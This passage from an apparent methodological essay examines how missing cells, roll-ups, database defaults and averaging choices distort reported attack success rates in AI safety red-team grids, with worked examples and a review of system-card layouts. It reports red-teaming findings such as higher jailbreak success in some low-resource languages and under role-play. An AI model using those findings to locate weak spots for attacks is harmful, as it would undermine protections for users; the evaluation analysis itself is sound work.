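- at random: P(missing | seen, unseen) = P(missing | seen)
- not at random: no simplification

Suppose a cell has 100 responses, 20 of them unsafe. If 30 responses are lost at random, about 14 of the remaining 70 will be unsafe, so the unsafe rate stays at about 20%. If the judge instead fails on 30 responses, 10 of them unsafe and 20 safe, then 10 of the remaining 70 are unsafe, and the rate falls to 14.3%.

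Nobody can tell from the results alone whether data are missing at random or not at random because, as *2.2 Concepts in incomplete data* points out, the information needed to tell is itself missing. This is the best argument for the codes, since a note that the server crashed or the judge failed gives evidence about the cause that later analysis cannot recover.

Evaluators can partly check whether missing results follow a pattern. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found incomplete results for 181 of the 4,576 models on a public leaderboard, saw no relationship with model size, publication date or overall performance, and dropped those models. Dropping 4% of the models is reasonable here, although the check covers only causes that the leaderboard records. In *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, only 1.15% of outputs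 are missing, but 217 of the 232 missing outputs belong to two models, and GPT-5.6 Luna lacks 77 of its 270 workplace-chat outputs. Rescoring on only the complete scenarios left both ends of the ranking unchanged but moved seven of the 18 models, all in the middle.

Refusals need special care in a safety grid because they depend on the prompt and are themselves results. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) lists safety refusals, along with slow connections and rate limits, as causes of completely random gaps. Treating refusals as random may be tolerable in a test of knowledge.

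### Which way the bias runs

Most gaps in a red-team grid exist because someone chose to test something else, and such choices tend to be related to what people expect to find or are able to test. It is therefore sensible to assume that the gaps are not random unless there is evidence that they are, but this does not establish in which direction they bias the results.

Sometimes a model would do worse in the empty cells than in the filled ones. Anyanwu and colleagues note that qualified red-teamers are particularly scarce for Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, languages in which some models do badly. GPT-4o Mini's attack success rate rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba, so a grid without Yoruba would make that model look safer than it is. But only two of the six models had a higher rate in Yoruba than in English, and three of the other four understood less than a third of the Yoruba prompts.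 In Pidgin, which the models mostly understood better, four of the six had a higher rate than in English.

A gap that depends only on language might technically count as missing at random, because the language is recorded. But that classification doesn't help if every cell for a language such as Yoruba is empty, because there are no results in that language from which to estimate the missing ones.

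The bias reverses if testers concentrate on known weak spots. A red team that finds a model vulnerable to role-play will probably send more role-play prompts and neglect the attack types that failed. The filled cells then show worse results than the empty ones would, and averaging them makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Publication can add to either bias. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) observe in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of problems in AI evaluation, that researchers like to publish novel attacks that worked, while failed attacks may go unreported. Developers have the opposite incentive, to disclose failed attacks and omit successful ones.

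Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, tried to estimate whether papers tend to report better or worse results than expected on public benchmarks, which mostly measure ability, not safety. The method fits one equation for whether a paper reports a result and another for the score, then checks whether their unexplained parts are correlated. A positive correlation means that papers tend to report better results than expected. The estimated correlation was 0.87 for a pair of image-recognition datasets and −0.90 for machine translation. In eight of the 13 fits, the estimate hit the limit of 1 or −1, a sign that the data were insufficient to determine it. Howe presents these results as a caution, not a measurement, and suggests that a correction would need a factor that affects whether a result gets reported but not the result itself, such as a page limit.

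### Marking estimates

An estimated cell is easy to mistake for a reported one because both contain numbers. Ulurmak and Kurban compiled public evidence on ten models and seven indicators, including capability, resistance to a single attack attempt, resistance to 100 attempts, and privacy. In their table of scores, a dagger marks 13 of the 70 base cells as estimated. A second table labels the source of each cell as "reported", "estimated" or "mixed" (partly reported and partly estimated). Publishing such a table is good practice, and few compilers of scores do it.

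However, the two sets of marks disagree. The second table has 38 reported cells, 27 estimated and five mixed, so 32 cells depend at least partly on estimates. Of those 32, 13 have a dagger and 19 don't. No other cells have one. Ulurmak and Kurban explain that the two markings are distinct because a composite can mix reported and estimated parts. That accounts for the five mixed cells, but those all have daggers, so it doesn't explain the 19 cells without one.

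Seven of those 19 are scores for resistance to 100 attempts, where one cell has a dagger and eight are "estimated". According to the paper, some open-weight models (those whose developers release the model files) score higher on this indicator than all four closed models. They are Llama 4, at 0.52, and Mistral Large 3, at 0.48. Neither score has a dagger, but the second table lists both as estimated.

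Marks can also disappear in a roll-up. Under the paper's rule, any average with an estimated input also gets a dagger, as Grok 4's core safety average does. The core safety averages for DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 have no dagger, though each includes two inputs that do. SDMX has a code for a related problem, a total that leaves out some of its subcategories. In a safety grid, that code would go on every all-language total that contains only English tests.

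## How slices and summary tables hide empty cells

A code for an empty cell is useful only in a table that shows the cell, and published tables seldom show base-level cells. A table of attack success rates by language and attack type combines all the models and hazards, so a single French role-play result is enough to fill the French role-play entry, and the table has no place for the codes that mark untested French role-play cells. A set of summary tables can therefore look complete when 95% of the grid is empty.

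### Why sparse grids give full summaries

Suppose a tester fills r base-level cells at random and then draws up a summary table with d entries, each combining the same number of base-level cells. For any one entry, a filled cell has a 1 in d chance of belonging to it, and so a chance of 1 − 1/d of missing it. The chance that all r filled cells miss it, leaving the entry empty, is at most

(1 − 1/d)^r ≤ e^(−r/d)

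where e is about 2.718. The exponent contains r/d, which is the average number of filled cells per entry. If the average is one, up to 37% of the entries will be empty. At three the figure falls to 5%, and at ten to 0.005%.

The formula doesn't include the number of base-level cells. If the tester adds another dimension with 50 values and keeps r the same, the grid becomes 50 times emptier, but the old summary tables stay as full as they were.

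In *The Database Explosion Problem*, a teaching note for database students, Calders derives this bound to explain why a complete data cube takes up so much storage. The main example has 500,000 records in ten dimensions of ten values each, so the records fill 0.005% of the ten billion base-level cells. The table below applies the formula to totals that keep some of the ten dimensions and sum over the rest.

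| Dimensions kept | Entries | Share empty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120,000 | practically none |
| 4 | 2,100,000 | practically none |
| 5 | 25,200,000 | 0.7% |
| 6 | 210,000,000 | 61% |
| 7 | 1,200,000,000 | 95% |
| 10 (base level) | 10,000,000,000 | 99.995% |

(Calders gives 0.8% for five dimensions and 94% for seven, slightly different from the formula's results.) A four-way table has 10,000 entries, so each entry gets 50 records on average, and its chance of being empty is below e^(−50), about 2 in 10^22. An analyst could look through all 2.1 million four-way totals without finding a blank.

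The totals fill up because each record counts towards one entry in every possible grouping. Ten dimensions give 1,024 groupings, so one record counts towards 1,024 entries. Calders estimates that the full cube in this example would be at least 350 times as large as the original data. A completely filled cube with twenty dimensions of ten values would be only 6.7 times as large as its original data, because its records share most of their totals. This growth is a storage problem for retailers, while safety testers have plenty of storage but can easily publish many more numbers than their tests can support.

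### A safety grid with 36,000 cells

Suppose a tester declares a grid of 10 models, 12 hazards, 20 languages and 15 attack types, which has 36,000 cells, and fills 1,800 of them at random, for a fill rate of 5%. The tester then publishes all six possible two-way tables, which have 1,190 entries in total. The last column of the table below shows what happens if 1,620 of the 1,800 filled cells are instead in English and the other 180 are spread at random over the remaining 19 languages.

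| Two-way table | Entries | Expected empty, random spread | Expected empty, mostly English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model × hazard | 120 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Model × attack type | 150 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Hazard × attack type | 180 | 0.01 | almost 0 |
| Model × language | 200 | 0.02 | 74 |
| Hazard × language | 240 | 0.13 | 104 |
| Language × attack type | 300 | 0.74 | 152 |
| All six | 1,190 | 0.9 | 330 |

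If the filled cells are spread at random, the six tables should have about one blank among their 1,190 entries, even though 34,200 of the 36,000 base-level cells are empty. A reader who saw all six would see almost no sign of the empty cells. Readers can tell very little from a full table about the level below it, because each entry needs only one filled cell. If all 300 entries for language and attack type have a number, the reader can be sure only that at least 300 cells are filled, or 0.8% of the grid.

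The gaps do appear in larger tables. The four possible three-way tables have 10,800 entries in total, about half of which would be empty. But the largest has 3,600 entries, too many to print, and analysts seldom look at three dimensions together. In *Data Cube Technology*, a set of university lecture slides, Bakker and Manegold (2018) observe that people exploring a cube use only a few of its dimensions at a time. They also describe the "cube shell", which saves space by storing only groupings of a few dimensions, such as three, and computing others on request.

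When most of the testing is in English, the three two-way tables that include language each have many blank entries, and the table of language by attack type is half blank. The other three tables are full, and each of their entries combines as many filled cells on average as before. If a tester publishes only those three full tables, which have 450 entries in total, readers can't tell whether the grid covers twenty languages evenly or is nine-tenths English.

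A list of results by language doesn't help much either. The other 19 languages average nine or ten filled cells each, so all twenty would almost certainly have a rate, and the tester could truthfully say the evaluation covers twenty languages. But every rate except the English one would rest on about 0.5% of that language's cells. The imbalance would be obvious if the list included the number of filled cells, which is 1,620 for English and about nine for French.

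Full summaries from a sparse grid have some value. If the tester chose the cells at random, the rate for each language is a fair estimate of the average over all that language's cells, just as a small random poll can estimate a country's opinion. But the rate can't show that any particular combination is safe. If one of the models complied with every harmful request in ten particular cells, a random 5% of the grid would miss all ten about 60% of the time. Few testers choose cells at random, so readers should expect something closer to the mostly English version.

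### Showing what lies beneath an entry

The most direct remedy is to show how many base-level cells each summary rate combines and how many of them are filled, right next to the rate. In the random version of the example, a typical entry for language and attack type would be marked "6 of 120", and one for hazard and attack type would be marked "10 of 200".

This shows that the grid is sparse but not that the tests are mostly in English, because the average entry for hazard and attack type is "10 of 200" in both versions. So the tester should also report how many values are present on each dimension the table leaves out. The ten filled cells beneath an entry would include about eight of the twenty languages if they were spread at random, but only about two in the mostly English version.

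Bakker and Manegold describe a 1998 method by Sarawagi and colleagues for finding unusual values in a data cube. It compares each cell with the value a statistical model predicts, then colours the summary cells by how surprising the values beneath them are, so an analyst can see where it is worth drilling down. A safety tester could similarly colour summary entries by the share of empty cells beneath them, which is easier to compute because it needs no statistical model.

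### Slices

A slice has the same problem if the tester rolls it up. In the random version, about 90 of the 1,800 cells in the French slice (5%) are filled. A table of French results by hazard has only 12 entries, so each combines seven or eight filled cells on average. The chance that any entry is blank is less than 1%, so the table will almost certainly look complete.

Choosing a slice can also hide gaps entirely. In the mostly English version, the English slice is 90% full at the base level, but the whole grid is only 5% full. A tester can publish this slice honestly and in full detail and still leave out nearly all the empty cells. The title "Results in English" would be enough for readers who already knew that the grid had twenty languages, but others need to know how full the remaining slices are, which a single line listing the fill rate for each language would show.

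### What the software leaves out

Rolling up and slicing hide gaps even in a table that shows all its blanks. Much database software also removes the blanks, by default or to save space.

An ordinary grouping query is the most common way empty cells get hidden. In SQL, a tester can group results by model, hazard, language and attack type and count the unsafe responses in each group. The database forms groups only from the rows it has, so a combination without rows has no group. For the constructed grid of 16 cells in the first section, this query returns ten rows and omits the six empty cells. Calders gives a minimal example with two records, (a, b, c) and (a, d, e). The finished cube has 14 entries but none for (a, b, e) or (a, d, c), although all their values occur in the data. Calders also measures sparsity only over the values that occur, as a fill rate based on the test log does, so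 the example counts as 50% empty.

The remedy is to start from the declared grid and attach the results to it. If the declared grid is a table with one row per cell, the query is:

```sql
SELECT g.model, g.hazard, g.language, g.attack_type,
       COUNT(t.unsafe) AS labelled_responses,
       SUM(t.unsafe)   AS unsafe_responses
FROM declared_grid AS g
LEFT JOIN results AS t
  ON  t.model       = g.model
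  AND t.hazard      = g.hazard
  AND t.language    = g.language
  AND t.attack_type = g.attack_type
GROUP BY g.model, g.hazard, g.language, g.attack_type;
```

A left join keeps every row of the first table, even those with no match in the second. The query therefore returns all 16 cells, and the six empty ones each have zero labelled responses and a NULL for unsafe responses. The tester should not replace that NULL with 0.

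Using `COUNT(*)` in this query would make an untested cell seem to have one response, because it counts the row that the join creates for an empty cell. Filtering the results with a `WHERE` clause, for example to keep only the labels from one judge model, would remove the empty cells again because they have no judge to match. The filter has to go inside the `ON` condition, where it limits the results before the database attaches them to the grid.

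In MDX, a query language for data cubes that Microsoft introduced in 1997, the analyst chooses values for the rows and columns, and the database returns every combination, with blanks where there are no data. Adding `NON EMPTY` to the rows removes each row that is blank in every column. Analysts routinely do this because a sales report with thousands of blank rows is unreadable, and Excel's pivot tables hide such rows by default.

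`NON EMPTY` removes a row only when all its cells are blank, so it hides complete gaps and leaves partial ones visible. In the 16-cell grid, suppose the rows are combinations of language and attack type, and the columns are combinations of model and hazard. The row for French without an attack has two results and two blanks, so it stays, and the reader can see that Model B has no results for plain French requests. The row for French role-play is blank in all four columns, so it is removed, and the reader can't see that nobody has tried role-play in French on either model.

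A tester can omit `NON EMPTY` from any table meant to show coverage. If the full set of combinations is too large to print, the tester can keep the keywords and state below the table how many rows they removed and which values those rows contain.

Iceberg cubes remove cells that have some data as well as cells that have none. The name compares a sparse cube to an iceberg, with only a small part above the water. The analyst sets a minimum count, and the database stores and displays only the cells that reach it. Bakker and Manegold write this condition in SQL-like notation as `having count(*) >= min support` and give 100 as an example of a minimum.

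Bakker and Manegold consider a cube with 100 dimensions and just two base-level cells, which agree on two dimensions and differ on the other 98. The full cube has 2^101 − 4 entries, more than 10^30, but only four of them combine both cells. A minimum count of two therefore reduces the cube to four entries. For sales data this is usually worthwhile, since the missing entries are combinations that hardly anyone bought.

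In a safety grid, the cut removes evidence. Suppose each filled cell in the 36,000-cell example has 50 responses and the tester sets the minimum at 100. All 1,800 filled cells fall below the minimum, so the cut removes the entire base level, but most summary tables remain. If the filled cells are spread at random, about 295 of the 300 entries for language and attack type still have enough responses to appear.

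With mostly English testing, the same table loses about 248 of its 285 entries for other languages. About 152 of those have no responses and the other 96 have fifty each, but a reader can't tell which are which. If 40 of the 50 responses in one of the 96 were unsafe, the tester would want to look at it immediately, yet the iceberg cube would omit it.

A rate based on few responses may be unreliable, so the tester can hide the rate and keep the count, with a note such as "50 responses, below the minimum of 100". An untested entry would then read "0 responses". If storage is tight, a list of the cells below the minimum takes far less space than the full cube, because it needs only the base level.

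### How developers lay out their results

A tester who has the results can easily change the software's defaults, but readers of a developer's safety report have only the tables the developer chose to print. Most large developers publish a system card describing the tests they ran before releasing each major model. Two cards from September 2026 show how the leading companies arrange their safety results. Both companies have since published newer cards: Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on November 9 and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17.

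Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test of single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. That makes 112 combinations of area and language. The main table combines them into one rate for each model and setting. Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of the prompts without a system prompt (the instructions that a developer gives a model) and to 99.53% with the Claude.ai website's system prompt.

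If the 112 combinations had equal numbers of prompts, a rate of 94.67% could come from a failure rate of about 5% in each, or from failure on every prompt in six combinations and on none in the other 106. Nothing in the card suggests anything so extreme, but the overall rate alone doesn't rule it out. The table also doesn't show whether all 112 combinations have prompts. They probably do, but the description "16 policy areas in seven languages" would also be true if only 16 of them did.

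Anthropic clearly has more detailed results, because it explains in the text that most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, came from requests about illegal substances. Readers know this only because Anthropic chose to mention it. It makes no similar comment about languages, so readers don't know whether results in Hindi, for example, were better or worse than in English.

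The card does cross some dimensions. For child safety and for suicide and self-harm, it gives results for both single requests and longer conversations, each with and without the website's instructions. In the longer conversations, a simulated user follows a script written by Anthropic's policy experts.

| Fable 5.1, without a system prompt | Single requests, harmless | Longer conversations, appropriate throughout |
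|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 99.90% | 84% (± 6) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% | 60% (± 14) |

The two columns use different measures, and one lapse is enough to fail a whole conversation, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Still, a reader who saw only the single-request results wouldn't know that the model did so much worse in longer conversations about self-harm. With the website's instructions, the 60% rises to 94%. Crossing hazard with type of test makes this kind of weakness visible. The single-request results combine all the tested languages, and Anthropic doesn't divide the conversations by language. The card has a separate part for prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material an AI agent reads, and divides those results by whether the agent is coding, using a computer or browsing.

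OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has a separate table or chart for each kind of test. One covers difficult requests across a range of harm categories. Another covers a fixed set of jailbreak prompts for biological, violence and cybersecurity hazards. This second table crosses hazard with the presence of an attack for only those three hazards. OpenAI's image-input tests include a hate category, for example, but the fixed jailbreak set doesn't cover it. Further results cover prompt injection and jailbreaks over several turns, where the model passes only if it resists every attempt up to a given number.

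OpenAI's card gives no breakdown by language in its sections on harmful requests and jailbreaks, whereas Anthropic's at least names the languages. But OpenAI does more to separate the types of attack. Half of its fixed jailbreak prompts came from an attacker model that it had not used to produce training data, which gives some evidence about how the model handles attacks it was not trained on.

Outside testers sometimes use the same layout. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) ranks seven models on four separate leaderboards, for standard benchmarks, adversarial attacks, multilingual tests and compliance. A reader can't tell from a model's positions on the adversarial and multilingual leaderboards how it responds to an attack in Korean. The report's stated priority is breadth of risk coverage over exhaustive scale. That is a sensible way to spend a limited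 budget, because a tester who covers only a few risks could miss serious ones. But when each dimension is covered separately, a few well-spread tests are enough to put a number next to every hazard, language and attack type on the list.

Anthropic could publish the number of prompts in each of its 112 combinations without revealing how the model did on any of them. Developers have a reasonable argument against also publishing the rate for each combination, since this could help attackers find the weak ones. The counts would still hint at which combinations are untested, but attackers can already easily try a request in another language, whereas readers of the card have no other way to find out what the developer tested.

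## Averaging over a grid with gaps

Anthropic's figure of 94.67% for Fable 5.1 combines results from 112 combinations of policy area and language. To produce a figure like this, a tester has to decide how much each cell counts and what to do about cells without a result. Different decisions can give very different figures from the same tests, as in this constructed row for one model, one hazard and one attack type:

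| Language | Unsafe responses | Tests | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 500 | 2% |
| French | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| Swahili | 3 | 10 | 30% |
| Telugu | none recorded | 0 | not run |

The pooled rate is the number of unsafe responses divided by the number of tests, 17 ÷ 610 = 2.8%. The mean of cell rates is the average of the three tested languages' rates, (2% + 4% + 30%) ÷ 3 = 12%. If the tester enters a zero for Telugu, that mean falls to 36% ÷ 4 = 9%. All three calculations are arithmetically correct, and a tester could call any of the results the model's average attack success rate.

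The pooled rate is much lower than the mean because 82% of the tests were in English, where the model did best. If every cell had the same number of tests, the two would be equal.

### Averages of averages

Gray and colleagues sorted summary functions into three classes by how much the database has to keep from each cell to work out the next level up. An average, for example, needs a sum and a count from each cell. *A Formal Framework of Aggregation for the OLAP-OLTP Model* (Lenz and Thalheim, 2009) defines these classes formally.

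| Class | Examples | What each cell has to keep | Use in a safety grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributive | count, sum, minimum, maximum | one number | number of unsafe responses, worst cell rate |
| Algebraic | average | a fixed, small set of numbers | attack success rate |
| Holistic | median, most frequent value, rank | no fixed limit | median cell rate |

With a distributive function, an analyst can summarise the parts, then summarise those results, and get the right answer for the whole. For example, the largest of several maximums is the overall maximum. Averages don't work this way. If a tester averages the English and French rates to get 3% for European languages, then averages that with the Swahili rate, the result is 16.5%. Averaging French and Swahili first gives 17%, and averaging that with English gives 9.5%. The two results differ only because the steps were done in a different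 order, and neither is the pooled rate or the mean of the three cell rates.

Lenz and Thalheim prove that averaging up a hierarchy is sound only if the hierarchy is balanced, so that each cell contains the same number of values. For other cases, their repair is again to keep a count in each cell. Two cells with n₁ and n₂ tests and rates r₁ and r₂ then combine into one cell with

n₁ + n₂ tests and a rate of (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂) ÷ (n₁ + n₂)

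English and French combine to give 600 tests at 2.3%. Adding Swahili gives 610 tests at 2.8%, and combining the languages in any other order gives the same result. But the repair always gives the pooled rate, so a tester who wants each language to count equally has to go back to the base-level cells.

Lenz and Thalheim also recommend the median because extreme values don't distort it. The median suits sales data with a few mistyped entries, but it is risky for a safety grid, where the extreme value may be the most important finding. The median across the three tested languages is 4%, and it would still be 4% if every Swahili response had been unsafe.

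### Three conditions for a valid roll-up

Database researchers call data summarizable if an analyst can compute a higher-level summary from lower-level ones and get the same answer as from the original records. In 1997 Lenz and Shoshani set out three conditions for this: the categories must not overlap, they must be complete, and the aggregation function must suit the measure. *Controlling the Correctness of Aggregation Operations During Sessions of Interactive Analytic Queries* (Simon, Amann and colleagues, 2021) restates and extends these conditions.

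Hospital records can break the first two. In an example from *Extending Practical Pre-Aggregation in On-Line Analytical Processing* (Pedersen, Jensen and Dyreson, 1999), a patient with two diagnoses is counted twice when an analyst adds up patients by diagnosis. Another patient, whose doctor recorded only the broad group "diabetes", is left out of a total built from more specific diagnoses. The sample data have three patients, and adding up the patients in each diagnosis family also gives three, but only because one patient is counted twice and another is missing. A total that matches the number of patients is therefore weak evidence that the categories are sound.

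Hazards overlap in the same way. A request for help tracking down and hurting a former partner involves both violent crime and privacy. Suppose a tester has 100 prompts for each of these hazards, 20 of which belong to both. All 20 draw unsafe responses, as do eight of the other 160. The true rate is 28 unsafe responses in 180 tests, or 15.6%. Adding the two hazards' counts gives 48 in 200, or 24%, because the 20 unsafe responses to shared prompts are counted twice. The tester can avoid this by giving each prompt one main hazard for totals, or by computing the total from the individual responses.

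Overlap can also appear when the categories look separate. Simon and colleagues give the example of adding up yearly counts of distinct products, which counts a product once for each year it sold. Similarly, a tester might report that 30 prompts drew an unsafe response under role-play and 30 under encoding. The number of prompts that drew one under at least one of the techniques could be anywhere from 30 to 60.

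Completeness requires every test to have a category at the level the tester is adding up. If some tests are logged only as "jailbreak", without an attack type, any total built from the attack types will omit them. Similarly, the rural addresses in Pedersen and colleagues' hospital data belong to a county but to no city, so a county total built from city totals omits them.

An empty cell raises a different completeness problem, and whether it counts as a failure depends on the definition. Lenz and Thalheim call categories complete if they cover everything in the database. Their formal cube contains only non-empty cells, so the row of four languages is complete, because the database has no Telugu results to leave out. Simon and colleagues find the 1997 condition unclear about where the list of all possible values should come from, and they take the list from a reference directory. In a safety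 grid, the declared grid is that directory, so the row is incomplete under this stricter reading.

Simon and colleagues show how a total can go wrong in this way without any visible error. In their example, an analyst starts from a list of cities with stores, looks up each city's population, and sums the populations by state. The figure for California is about 6% too low, mainly because Palo Alto has no store and so never entered the list. Their method rejects such a sum, but they suggest it could instead be allowed with a label saying that it covers only cities with stores. Labelling would suit a safety grid better than rejection, which would rule out nearly every summary. The 12%, for example, could accurately be labelled "English, French and Swahili" but not "all languages".

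The third condition concerns the measure. Hachicha and Darmont (2012), in *Summarizability Issues in Multidimensional Models*, illustrate it with temperatures, which an analyst can average but not usefully sum. The original scheme divides measures into flows, which build up over a period; stocks, which describe a single moment; and values per unit, such as a price. The number of test responses is a flow, so a tester can sum it over languages and dates. The number of prompts in a test set is more like a stock. If a tester runs the same 500 prompts on three dates, there are 1,500 responses but still 500 prompts.

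An attack success rate is a value per unit, and Simon and colleagues limit how such ratios can be combined. In their example, an analyst may take the minimum or maximum of several cities' unemployment rates but may not sum or average them. An analyst who knew the size of each city's workforce could weight the rates by it to get the state's actual unemployment rate. Weighting by the number of tests looks similar, but the size of a workforce doesn't depend on who measures it, whereas the tester chose to run 500 tests in English and ten in Swahili. The pooled rate of 2.8% therefore applies only to this set of tests. With 500 tests in each of the three languages and the same cell rates, it would have been 12%.

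### Skipping the gap or counting it as zero

Oracle's *OLAP Application Developer's Guide* for its 10g database has an example with four cells, three containing 2, 4 and 6 and one empty. The Average operator skips the empty cell and gives 12 ÷ 3 = 4. The Hierarchical Average operator counts all four cells and gives 12 ÷ 4 = 3. According to the guide, analysts should use the hierarchical operators only when they want empty cells to count as zeros instead of missing data.

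Counting empty cells as zero often suits sales data. The guide describes an absence of data as "no activity", and if one of four shops sold nothing, average sales per shop really are 3. But zero is the best possible attack success rate, so counting Telugu as zero gives the model a perfect score in a language nobody tested. A tester could also improve the average by listing more languages without testing them. Adding six untested languages to the row would lower it from 9% to 3.6%.

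As with the failed outputs that *Benchy* counts as zero, the direction of the error depends on whether the tester measures safe responses or successful attacks. The tested languages average 88% safe responses, and counting Telugu as zero lowers this to 66%, equivalent to an attack success rate of 34%.

These are two of many options. Lenz and Thalheim count sixteen definitions of the average when values may be null, though at one point they say "at least nine". The sum can treat a null as zero, a default value, a statistical expectation or an undefined value, and the count it is divided by has four options of its own, which makes 4 × 4. They write SQL's average as a sum that treats nulls as zero, divided by a count that includes them, which would give 3 in Oracle's example. But the standard `AVG` function ignores nulls in both the sum and the count, and gives 4. To get 3, an analyst would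 have to write something like `SUM(x) / COUNT(*)`.

Lenz and Thalheim prefer the definition that treats a null as undefined in both the sum and the count. If the undefined value carries through the addition, the row has no average until someone decides how to handle the empty Telugu cell. This is the most honest way to report a small table with one or two gaps, but in a grid with 5% of its cells filled, almost every average would be undefined.

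### Bounds and the direction of the error

The tester can calculate the lowest and highest possible averages instead of choosing a single value for Telugu. The mean over all four languages would be 9% if Telugu's true rate were 0%, and 136% ÷ 4 = 34% if it were 100%. So the four-language mean is between 9% and 34%, taking the three tested rates at face value. Counting the gap as zero gives 9%, the most favourable figure that the results allow.

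More generally, let f be the fill rate and T the mean rate of the tested cells. If U is the mean rate that the untested cells would have had, the mean over the whole grid is

fT + (1 − f)U

Since U must be between 0 and 1, the grid mean is between fT and fT + (1 − f). This range has width 1 − f, the share of empty cells. That is 25 percentage points for the row of languages, but 95 points for a grid with a fill rate of 5%, where a tested mean of 12% would be compatible with any grid mean from 0.6% to 95.6%. These bounds require no assumptions about the untested cells, so they are useful mainly when most of the grid is full.

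The same formula shows when skipping the gaps makes a model look too safe. A tester who skips them reports T, so the error is

T − [fT + (1 − f)U] = (1 − f)(T − U)

This is negative only if U is greater than T. Skipping gaps therefore overstates safety only if the untested cells are worse, on average, than the tested ones. If Telugu's true rate were 40%, the four-language mean would be 19%, and the reported 12% would be too low. If it were 8%, the mean would be 11%, and 12% would be slightly too high, even though the model does worse in Telugu than in English or French. Because the Swahili result raises the tested average to 12%, skipping Telugu overstates the model's safety only if Telugu's rate is above 12%.

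An empty cell therefore does not by itself show that a published average is too low. That depends on why the cell is empty, and in particular on whether the data are missing not at random. Counting gaps as zero is harder to defend, because its error is −(1 − f)U, which is never positive. The method therefore overstates safety unless the model would have had a perfect record in every untested cell.

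The pooled rate of 2.8% is far below the range of 9% to 34%. The two measure different quantities, because the pooled rate gives English 82% of the weight instead of a quarter. A tester has to fix the weights before putting bounds on an average, since bounds on the pooled rate also depend on how many Telugu tests the tester imagines running. The rate would be between 2.7% and 4.4% with ten tests, and between 1.1% and 63.2% with 1,000.

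### How pooling can reverse a comparison

Weights matter even more when models are compared. In the next hypothetical example, a tester ran 1,000 tests on each of two models, some with plain prompts and some with attacks.

| Model | Plain prompts | Attacked prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 900 (2%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 58 of 1,000 (5.8%) |
| B | 1 of 100 (1%) | 270 of 900 (30%) | 271 of 1,000 (27.1%) |

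Model B is safer than Model A both on plain prompts and under attack, but its pooled failure rate is nearly five times Model A's. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it occurs because 90% of Model A's tests were plain prompts while 90% of Model B's were attacks. A red team could easily produce data like this by concentrating its attacks on the newer of two models.

Lenz and Thalheim list the paradox among the ways that OLAP summaries mislead. Meeting the three conditions for summarizability doesn't prevent it. This table meets all three: the two kinds of prompt don't overlap, there are no gaps, and the tester summed counts, which is the right way to combine them. Each model's total is correct, but the totals are not comparable.

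To compare the models fairly, the tester has to use the same weights for both. If w is the weight on attacked prompts, between 0 and 1, Model A's rate is 2 + 38w percent and Model B's is 1 + 29w percent. Model B's rate is lower by 1 + 9w percentage points, so B is safer at any weight. When w is 0.5, for example, the rates are 21% for A and 15.5% for B.

Equal weights don't help if the models have different gaps. Suppose the tester never attacked Model A. The mean of its tested cells is then 2%, against 15.5% for Model B, which again ranks the models the wrong way round. An empty cell is an extreme case of uneven testing because it gets zero weight. The tester can restrict the comparison to cells with results for both models, which gives 2% against 1%. This leaves out all 900 of Model B's attacked prompts, so the tester should report them separately.

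Often neither model is better everywhere. If Model A had a rate of 1% on plain prompts and 40% under attack, and Model B had 2% and 30%, then Model A would have the lower average if attacked prompts had less than one eleventh of the weight, and Model B would if they had more. Which model is safer overall depends on how much attacks matter to the person asking, so more testing would not settle it.

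### Choosing the weights

Every headline average depends on a choice of weights, including the one MLCommons publishes for its jailbreak benchmark. Three common choices are weighting by use, weighting all cells equally, and looking only at the worst cell. The next table shows the result of each choice for the four languages, with invented shares of use: 90% English, 8% French, 1% Swahili and 1% Telugu.

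| Summary | Telugu skipped | Telugu anywhere from 0% to 100% | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by use | 2.4% | 2.4% to 3.4% | estimating harm from requests that follow the usual mix of languages |
| Equal weights | 12% | 9% to 34% | describing performance across the grid |
| Worst cell | 30% | 30% to 100% | judging what an attacker who can choose the language could achieve |

Weighting by use suits a developer who wants to know how many unsafe responses the public will receive. The gap then has little effect on the average, because the untested language accounts for only 1% of requests. Retailers treat rare combinations the same way, and for ordinary users this is reasonable. The right weights are hard to find, though. They should reflect how many harmful requests arrive in each cell, but a developer is more likely to know the languages of all requests, including harmless ones.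 The shares can also change. If people learned that the model was easier to misuse in Swahili, some would switch to that language, and the average would rise without any change in the model.

Equal weights require no data on use, and they keep a large English test set from dominating the average. But the average then depends on how finely the tester divides the grid. If the tester split Swahili into its Kenyan and Tanzanian varieties and both had a rate of 30%, the mean of the tested cells would rise from 12% to 16.5%, even though the model would be no more dangerous. A tester who uses equal weights should therefore fix the categories before seeing the results.

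An average is the wrong summary of the risk from a determined attacker, who needs only one weak cell. The natural choice is the worst cell, and because a maximum is distributive, the tester can find it from the maximums of smaller tables. But when the grid has gaps, the worst tested cell gives only a lower bound on the maximum for the whole grid. Filling in the Telugu results could only raise the 30% maximum or leave it unchanged.

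This makes the worst tested cell more useful for rejecting a safety claim than for supporting one. If a developer promises that no language has a rate above 10%, a true rate of 30% in Swahili breaks the promise whatever happens in Telugu. If the worst tested rate were 5%, the promise could still be false. The measure also favours developers who test less: one who tested only English would report a worst cell of 2%. For a fair comparison, both models need results in the same cells, as with averages. (The worst cell is also often one with few tests, like Swahili with ten, where chance has a large effect on the rate.)

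A tester doesn't have to choose only one. If the base-level counts are public, readers can apply the weights that suit their own purpose.

### How much the mix matters in published benchmarks

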